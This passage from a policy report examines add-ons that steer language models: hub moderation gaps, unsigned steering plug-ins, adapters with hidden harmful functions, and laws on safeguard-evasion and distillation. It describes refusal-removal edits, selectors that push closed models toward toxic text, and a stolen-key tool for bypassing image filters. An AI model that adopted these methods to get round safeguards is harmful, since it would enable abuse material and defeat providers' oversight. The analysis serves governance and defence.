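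Staged disclosure has limits for open-weight models too. Anyone can download the base models, and the code Han and Takahashi plan to publish presumably includes the step that computes the direction, so a capable person could recreate a withheld file. The plan would mainly slow down people who can load a finished file but can't make one. Han and Takahashi concede that nobody can prevent such edits to open weights, and they found models on a public hub whose makers had already removed the refusals. Their release policy also doesn't specify reviewers or criteria for the misuse review.

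### What hubs forbid and what they host

Hugging Face, a leading model hub, hosted over 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to AI Forensics (2026), a research group that investigates online platforms. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an entry in ConductAtlas, a database that tracks companies' terms, lists absolute bans on sexual material involving minors and on unlawful content. Another ConductAtlas entry quotes a ban on content designed to disrupt or damage. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and users who disagree can complain by email. A clause quoted by ConductAtlas also lets Hugging Face moderate content outside its listed categories, with consent as "a core value". ConductAtlas captured the policy on August 22, 2026, in a version dated April 10, 2025.

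After Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms to require account holders to take steps to reduce the risk that the models they upload will be misused to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce this rule when it learns of a breach. The rule wouldn't require the maker of a selector to guard against ordinary hate speech or misinformation, but Hugging Face could still act against such a selector under its broader powers.

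Civitai, a hub for image models, deleted at least 50,000 models designed to recreate real people's likenesses after it changed its policy, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users re-uploaded some of them to Hugging Face, which didn't respond to 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate them.

Other investigations suggest that Hugging Face enforces its rules inconsistently. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities. The models breached the content policy and had explicit file names. AI Forensics found models built specifically to "undress" a person in a photograph. According to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), seven of the nine image-editing tools that AI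 Forensics tested produced fake nudes without anyone bypassing a safeguard. The OECD labels its summary as AI-generated, and nine tools are too few to show how common such tools are among millions.

Part of the difficulty, according to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, is that the potential for harmful or unintended output grows as models become able to produce more varied content. The company says it weighs each case in context and discusses it with staff and users. That may be sensible for ambiguous models, but it doesn't explain why models with explicit file names stayed up.

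All of these cases involve image models, whose names or sample pictures often reveal their purpose. Moderators have much less evidence of a selector's purpose, because its weights are numbers that turn a passage into a score. A hub that misses openly labelled pornography generators would probably also miss a harmful selector with a neutral description.

### Missing checks

In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited eight open-source libraries and distribution platforms for steering plug-ins, which change an open-weight model's internal activations while it runs. They found no digital signatures or other checks that a file was intact. The plug-ins could read and change any layer of the model, and nothing recorded what they did.

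Hubs reportedly don't verify uploaders' identities or test what a plug-in does when loaded. An identity check makes it harder for a banned developer to return under another name. A signature lets a user confirm that a file comes from a particular developer and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. However, a known developer can sign a harmful file, so neither check replaces testing.

Hubs for image adapters have a similar gap. According to Chen and colleagues, platforms such as Civitai and the Chinese hub LibLib lack tools to search an adapter's weights for harmful functions. Automatic scanners and human reviewers check preview images and may look for copies of popular adapters, but adapters with hidden functions passed review on both platforms. Reviewers couldn't examine every adapter by hand, because there are too many. A case study cited by Chen and colleagues counted 868,069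 adapters trained on Civitai in a month, or about 20 a minute.

*LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) calls for adapter libraries to document training data, intended use, known limitations and, where appropriate, access restrictions. In the paper's own method, for each request, software picks three of 48 adapters at each of 64 places in a Llama 2 model. A single place has 17,296 possible sets of three, so users can't work out which adapters shaped an answer. Documentation may therefore be the only warning that users and reviewers get of a serious flaw in an adapter.

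But developers don't always know, or say, how their changes affect safety. Han and Takahashi tested seven models derived from Meta's small Llama 3.2 model, and six scored lower on safety than Meta's own instruction-tuned version, by between 1 and 14 points. Three of the six were built for programming or calling software functions, which have no obvious connection with safety. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their results don't show how common such drops are across the hub. They also found that developers' published safety notes were a poor guide to how much the safety adapter would help a model, and they recommend measuring instead.

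Han and Takahashi's evaluation uses 15 benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. Running all of them on Hugging Face's 2.9 million models would require more than 36 billion answers, so a hub would have to choose which components to test, perhaps those that spread quickly or that users report. The results would also contain errors, since the evaluation's automatic judges labelled some answers that began by describing an attack as refusals.

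Testing components one at a time can also miss unsafe combinations. Ding (2026) found in *Colluding LoRA* that weight adapters that each pass review may be unsafe together. Testing every pair in a library of 10,000 adapters would mean checking nearly 50 million combinations.

All of this evidence comes from components for open models. The table gives an assessment of how far each check would apply to add-ons for closed models.

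| Check | Weight adapter for an open model | Selector or controller for a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for malicious code | Finds some dangerous files, but not harmful training | The same |
| Verified uploader | Makes it harder for a banned developer to return | The same |
| Digital signature | Shows who signed the file and whether anyone has altered it | The same |
| Documentation | Should cover training data, purpose, limits and base model | Should also name the closed model used in training, because results differ between models |
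| Test of actual effect | The hub can load the adapter into the base model | The hub needs access to the closed model, and the provider may change that model later |

The last check might not cost much for a selector. At the price Sun and colleagues paid per StrategyQA question, 12,538 similar prompts would cost about $67, though using a newer model would probably cost more. Getting permission is the larger obstacle, because a hub that sends thousands of harmful requests looks like an attacker to the provider. Providers could run the tests themselves or give hubs special accounts.

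A hub could also test part of an add-on without the closed model. It could give a selector pairs of prepared passages and see which it picks, or read the guidance a controller writes for a set of test requests. These tests would reveal an openly harmful component, but they wouldn't show what happens when the closed model refuses, or what a general-purpose component might do after somebody retrains it.

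### Arguments over restricting components

The strongest objection to restrictions is that a general-purpose selector or controller contains no harmful content to detect. A controller can start as an ordinary open-weight language model, and a selector as a small model that reads text. Even a selector that gives toxic passages high scores may have a good purpose, since a moderator needs the same scores to remove them, and inspecting the weights doesn't reveal which use the developer intended.

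Selectors are also cheap to rebuild. Sun and colleagues paid a few dollars to use the closed model when training one, though a misuser would also need a computer, suitable examples and some skill. Someone with all three would lose little if a hub deleted their selector.

Controllers can be harder to replace, because training one directly with a leading closed model is expensive. Withholding a finished controller could therefore prevent some misuse. It would prevent less if developers can train a controller with a cheaper model and then transfer it to the leading one, as Asawa and colleagues did.

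Restrictions would put the benefits of openness at risk. If hubs removed general-purpose selector code, a hospital might have to choose between uploading its records to a tuning service and going without an adapted model. Public components also let outsiders check developers' claims. Han and Takahashi could measure how fine-tuning had changed the models' safety because the weights were available. Limiting access to approved researchers would shut out people without the right affiliation, who may be the most willing to test a company's claims.

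The privacy argument is stronger for publishing code than for publishing everything trained with it. D Souza and colleagues warn that even the short numerical summaries their method stores for each adapter may preserve information about the examples they were computed from, especially when there are few examples. They suggest setting minimum group sizes or adding noise. A hospital can therefore use a public method and still have good reason to keep its trained selector private.

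The usual reply to these objections is that restrictions don't need to stop everyone. They can still make components take more time, money or skill to obtain and use, which matters most to people who can't build one themselves. Hubs remove many of these obstacles. Hugging Face's "Spaces", for example, let people use a model in a browser without installing anything. If the company closes a harmful Space, some users will find the model elsewhere and run it on their own equipment, but others may give up.

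Civitai's deletions offer a little evidence for this. The 5,000 models that 404 Media found on Hugging Face amount to at most a tenth of those that Civitai deleted. So most of the deleted models were not in that collection, though they may have reappeared elsewhere, and nobody measured how many users stopped looking. These were image models that worked as soon as a user loaded them, whereas the provider's safeguards already make an add-on for a closed model harder to use.

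The main weakness in the argument for deleting harmful files is that people can publish copies. Suppose 1,000 people want a harmful selector and 50 of them could build one. Deleting the hosted version stops the other 950, but only until one of the 50 publishes a replacement. The benefit then depends on how quickly hubs find the replacement, which is another reason for them to verify uploaders and share information about removed files.

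The case for restricting a finished add-on aimed at a harmful target is much stronger than the case for restricting general training code. The add-on saves an unskilled misuser nearly all the work, while the code has many legitimate uses and skilled people can easily rewrite it. Since the weights alone may not reveal the target, a hub would have to judge an add-on by its training data, description and test results. Researchers who build a harmful add-on to test a closed model's safeguards can give it to the provider first, and publish their measurements without the trained weights.

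## Which laws and government policies apply

Anyone who trains or runs an add-on with a closed model does so under a contract with the model's provider. Most government rules cover large models, high-risk uses or foreign copying, so few apply to a small component outside the closed model. A rule may also bind only some of the parties involved, who include the add-on's maker, its user, the hub that hosts it and the provider.

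### Providers' terms of use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid harmful uses and attempts to get around safeguards. They also forbid customers from using their models to develop competing ones. Building a selector or controller for a harmless purpose is probably allowed, since these add-ons need a large model to work with and so hardly compete with closed models.

The wording of the contract still matters. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, in force when *BBOX-ADAPTER* appeared, let customers train classifiers on its models' outputs as long as they did not distribute the classifiers. A selector is much like a classifier, because it reads and scores text. If OpenAI had considered selectors competing models, a hospital could have relied on this exception to train one for its own use, but not to share the weights on a model hub. A distilled stand-in like the one Lu and colleagues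 trained is closer to a breach, because it directly imitates the closed model, though only on one narrow task.

A provider's terms of service bind only the people who accept them. Users of an add-on accepted them when they opened an account with the closed model's provider. The add-on's maker has also accepted them if training involved the closed model, but someone who trains an add-on entirely on an open-weight model never deals with that provider. A hub that hosts the file has no contract with the provider either. The provider can immediately close the account of a user who breaks the terms. It can also sue, but a lawsuit is slow and often pointless if the user gave a false name or lives abroad.

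### Microsoft's lawsuit over a tool for evading safeguards

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had stolen customers' API keys, which work like passwords, and used them to enter its Azure OpenAI Service. It said they had also built software that let others use this access to make images the service was supposed to block. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged members of the group, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

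Microsoft divided the network into creators, who wrote the tools, providers, who adapted and supplied them, and users, who made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. The lawsuit was therefore aimed at makers and distributors as well as users. Its main claims rested on four federal laws:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits unauthorised access to computers.
- The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works.
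- The Lanham Act protects trademarks.
- The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act covers organised criminal schemes.

Microsoft added claims under state law for interfering with its computers and its contracts.

The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. It granted these orders early in the case, when it was deciding whether Microsoft was likely to win. They show that a provider can quickly get a court's help against a service that runs on stolen keys, but they don't settle whether the software would have been illegal without the keys.

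A customer who attaches a selector to a paid account probably does not commit a computer crime just by using a valid key in a way that breaks the provider's terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who may enter part of a computer system does not violate the CFAA by using that access for a forbidden purpose. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits.

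The DMCA is more relevant to tool makers, because it also bans distributing some tools. A tool is covered if its maker designed it mainly to get around a lock on a copyrighted work, if it has little other commercial use, or if someone markets it for that purpose. Sun and colleagues' selector, built and tested for mathematics and science questions, meets none of these conditions. A selector trained and advertised for defeating safeguards might meet all three, but a court would also have to accept that a model's refusal is such a lock. That argument seems weak, because a refusal limits what the model will write, not who can access its software.

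### Open-source components under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 25(4), a company that supplies a component for such a system must sign a written agreement with the system's provider, setting out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who publish a component under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

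This exemption probably covers a free selector, which can only score text. It is less clear whether it covers a controller. Li and colleagues' controller is a version of Llama 3, which can write about almost anything, and further training for one job may not change its legal category.

The exemption doesn't remove the duties on the finished system. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that combines a closed model with a free selector to rank job applicants must show that the combination meets them. If the selector's maker won't explain how it was trained, the company has to do its own testing or choose another selector.

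### Whether an add-on modifies the closed model

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one, and must then document it and publish a summary of its training data. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 apply this to modifications that use more than one third of the original model's training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it. If the original model is in the Act's systemic-risk category and the company doesn't know its training compute, it can instead use one third of the threshold for that category, which is 10^25 operations.

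An add-on that leaves the weights untouched is probably not a modification in this sense, because there is no new version of the closed model for anyone to provide. The Commission's test also measures training compute, not changes in behaviour. There is some case for counting add-ons as modifications, because they can change behaviour as much as retraining does. Proxy-tuning, for example, made a plain model behave much like its safety-trained version. But the Act has a separate category, AI system, for the combination of model and add-on. Under Article 25(1), someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties for that system, whether or not any weights have changed.

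A controller can still be a modification of the small model it started from. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter controller on 100 million tokens. This takes

6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8 ≈ 5 × 10^18 operations.

Meta trained the original Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took about 7 × 10^23 operations. One third of that is about 50,000 times the controller's total. Even if the controller counted as a modification of the closed model, its total would be nearly 700,000 times smaller than one third of 10^25 operations. The guideline therefore excludes ordinary add-ons by so wide a margin that the legal definition of a modification hardly matters.

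The EU AI Act affects add-on misuse mainly through the provider of the closed model. Providers of models with systemic risk must test those models against attacks and reduce serious risks. Testing a model with add-ons attached would fit that duty, though the Act doesn't mention it. A hub doesn't become a model's provider merely by hosting a file someone else uploaded.

### Why compute thresholds miss small components

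American rules based on compute leave an even wider gap. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also defined covered models as having at least tens of billions of parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter controller fell below both the compute and size thresholds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

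The original text of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, was unusual in covering some copies of large models. That text, which the legislature passed in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and to models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million. A rival company's copy could exceed the $5 million threshold, but Sun and colleagues' selector would not. It cost $3.48 to train for StrategyQA (not counting their own computer), which is less than a millionth of the threshold.

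Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, which combines the 10^26 threshold with a revenue test for the strictest duties. A company that distils a frontier model should check the amended definition rather than the 2025 text. Neither approach covers the maker of an ordinary add-on.

This gap is partly deliberate. Most of an add-on's power comes from the closed model, whose provider is already above the thresholds, and a rule that covered every small component would apply to hundreds of thousands of harmless adapters a month. But a threshold on training compute treats a selector for mathematics the same as one for hate speech. Laws against what the user does with the output, such as fraud or threats, apply regardless of the tool's size.

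### The White House memorandum

The US government's newest policies concern distillation, not steering. On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of executive departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. In it, the office accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale by using proxy accounts and methods for bypassing safeguards.

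Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memorandum's four commitments. The administration will tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts, help them coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. These commitments create no duties for those who make, use or host add-ons, or even for providers.

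The text named no companies (Defense One, 2026), but the day after its release, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). Moonshot has denied that K3's improvements came from distillation and attributed them to changes in the model's architecture (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

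### H.R. 8283

Congress has considered going further. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), on April 15. As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also meet one of three conditions:

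- It gets around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs or interactions to develop, train or improve another model.

Officials could infer the purpose of the querying from its volume and timing, its focus on particular capabilities, or the use of coordinated accounts. Training that the owner has authorised or that complies with the owner's terms is excluded.

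Under the bill, the State Department would have 180 days to identify foreign attackers and the foreign resellers that knowingly supply them with accounts. It would then publish the attackers' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The President could choose to freeze the property of those it identifies. A committee of agencies would also vote on whether to add attackers and resellers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, says it would close a loophole that lets China distil American models instead of training its own on restricted chips.

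The Entity List provision requires a vote only on attacks that happen after the first assessment is complete. The assessment is due within 180 days of enactment and the vote within 210, so if the assessment took the full 180 days, the first vote would cover about a month of new attacks. The campaigns that companies disclosed in February 2026 would not trigger a vote, though the President could still freeze the property of the companies behind them, and existing law already lets Commerce add those companies to the list.

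Training an add-on could count as an extraction attack under this bill, but steering a closed model into toxic text doesn't, because it doesn't develop or improve another model. For example, a graduate student in Toronto might use her own paid account to train an advisor, which by Asawa and colleagues' calculation might take 32,000 requests about one kind of task. If the provider's terms forbid training any other model on its outputs, she meets the third condition without deceiving anyone. The bill's definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who conducts an extraction attack, even one from an allied country such as Canada.

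Her best defence would be that learning which advice works does not extract the closed model's capabilities. She could also argue that many terms of service forbid only the training of competing models. No administration is likely to sanction such a student, but the text leaves that decision to the administration. The sanctions apply only to foreign persons, so they would not cover an American student who did the same.

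| Rule | Maker of the add-on | User | Hub | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Bound if training used the provider's service | Bound | Not bound | Writes and enforces them |
| CFAA | At risk if involved in unauthorised access | At risk with stolen keys, probably not for breaking terms alone | Unlikely to be liable for hosting a file | Can sue |
| EU AI Act | Few duties for a free selector, less clear for a controller | Duties in high-risk uses | Not the model's provider merely by hosting it | Must document the model, and test it if it has systemic risk |
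| RAISE Act | Far below the thresholds | None | None | Covered if large enough |
| H.R. 8283, if enacted | Foreign makers whose training counts as extraction | Not covered for steering alone | Not covered for hosting alone | May report attacks voluntarily |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22. The vote was unanimous, according to the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank. Huizenga later proposed attaching the bill to a larger measure, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The bill doesn't appear to have become law by early December 2026. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it on November 15, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

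This bill's last chance to pass in this Congress was probably as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other bills, all about China's access to advanced chips or the equipment to make them. The final text had not yet come out, so this bill could still be added. If this bill doesn't pass by early January, it lapses, and its Republican sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

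### Sanctions so far

The Commerce Department can already put a company on the Entity List, and needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests. It listed the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.AI) in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military.

Politics has been a bigger obstacle to sanctions than law. A committee of agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to a Reuters report summarised in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In mid-November 2026, Hansen was still calling for Entity List sanctions over distillation. Later that month, Commerce listed seven Southeast Asian companies, including the data centre company Megaspeed,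 which had been accused of helping China obtain restricted chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Limits on computing power may affect the accused companies more than a rule about distillation would. A Commerce rule that took effect on November 19 covers some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China. According to VOA, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects measures against distillation to have an effect sooner, because they affect the later training that developers use to update existing models. Limits on remote computing would mainly affect the large initial training runs behind flagship models.

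### The case for targeted intervention

*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, argues for government action because providers can detect copying but can't punish it enough to deter it. The companies doing the copying presumably knew they were breaking providers' terms and continued because they expected little punishment. Resellers earn more as they pass on more traffic, and no single provider can put them out of business.

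IAPS recommends that the government consider adding the companies to the Entity List. It also recommends assessing whether to sanction them under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which requires at least five of twelve listed sanctions against foreigners responsible for significant theft of trade secrets. IAPS also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to explore minimum standards for defending models against distillation.

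The trade-secret recommendation has the weakest legal basis. A provider sells its model's answers to anyone who accepts the terms, so a single answer is hard to call a secret. IAPS suggests that the capabilities extracted through millions of answers might together qualify, but admits this would be a novel interpretation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* supports sanctions but does not propose starting with this law, partly for that reason. It proposes first listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then issuing a new executive order that could block American cloud companies from renting them computing power for AI training. It recommends a full freeze on their property only if they continue the distillation.

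Just Security also describes the limits of its plan. Listed Chinese companies have created new subsidiaries within weeks, and some developers have carried their training data to foreign data centres. China could retaliate by restricting exports of heavy rare earths, which the United States can't currently separate on a meaningful scale. For these reasons, a listing alone would probably make copying harder but not end it.

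### The case for restraint

Sokhansanj and other critics want the government to find out how much distillation contributes before it imposes strong measures. IAPS acknowledges the disagreement but calls for precautions regardless of how well distillation currently works. That argument is stronger for measures with small downsides than for those with large ones. If distillation contributes little, standards and information sharing would still have some value, whereas sanctions could bring retaliation for almost no benefit.

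H.R. 8283 would partly answer this objection, because its assessment must cover the economic and security consequences of successful attacks. Just Security expects the assessment to show how much individual companies rely on distillation, which isn't yet publicly known. But the power to freeze property depends only on identifying an attacker, so the President could use it even if the assessment found that the attacks had achieved little.

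Other critics accept the bill's purpose but want a narrower text. The Center for Data Innovation says existing laws are probably too weak against large, state-affiliated campaigns, but it wants the bill changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains the objection to relying on terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often, so a provider could widen the reach of federal sanctions by editing its terms. The proposed remedy is to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction.

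That change would exclude the student in Toronto, who used her own name and account. It would still cover the campaigns Anthropic described, which relied on fraudulent accounts. The main drawback is that a company could buy millions of answers under its own name, in breach of the terms, and escape sanctions. The provider could still close that company's account and would know whom to sue.

何 also reports a call for Congress to require a public summary of the evidence behind every name on the list of attackers. The bill as introduced bars the State Department from including providers' confidential information in the published list without their permission. This protects providers' security methods, but an accused company might see little of the evidence against it.

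### Proposals that would burden lawful work

Full property freezes could disrupt research on add-ons more than any rule about add-ons. Asawa and colleagues and Agrawal and colleagues both built their advisors from Alibaba's Qwen models, and the September advisory accuses Alibaba of distillation. An article in Just Security warns that freezing a Chinese developer's property would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on its open-weight models. Cloud companies and model platforms would also have to screen their customers. The article recommends grace periods and general licences, which permit whole categories of activity without individual applications.

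In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies recommended that Congress make it a crime to distil a model intentionally in violation of its terms of service. Unlike the sanctions in H.R. 8283, such a law could apply to Americans. Researchers who wanted to distil a small stand-in, as Lu and colleagues did in an experiment costing less than $30, might then need legal advice on whether doing so was a crime.

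Voluntary standards would burden researchers much less. The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on October 22, 2026, would direct NIST to work with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and to publish voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Providers have a commercial interest in a broad definition, so NIST should also consult people who lawfully adapt closed models. The minimum standards that IAPS favours could be more demanding, especially for small companies that would have to monitor traffic and verify customers.

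Providers limit what they tell each other about suspected copiers because they aren't sure what competition law allows. An article in Just Security proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission confirm that companies may share narrow security information, as the two agencies did for cybersecurity in 2014. The proposal comes from the Law Reform Institute, the author's own organisation. Clearer antitrust guidance would restrict almost nobody, but customers would still need some protection, because a mistaken report could cause an honest customer to lose access to several providers at once.

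何 lists a legal exemption for safety research among the proposed changes to H.R. 8283. The exemption would help researchers determine how dangerous add-ons are, because testing the added risk directly involves sending requests that providers' terms normally forbid without permission. But an exemption from sanctions wouldn't require providers to keep these researchers' accounts open, so the tests would still depend on providers' consent.
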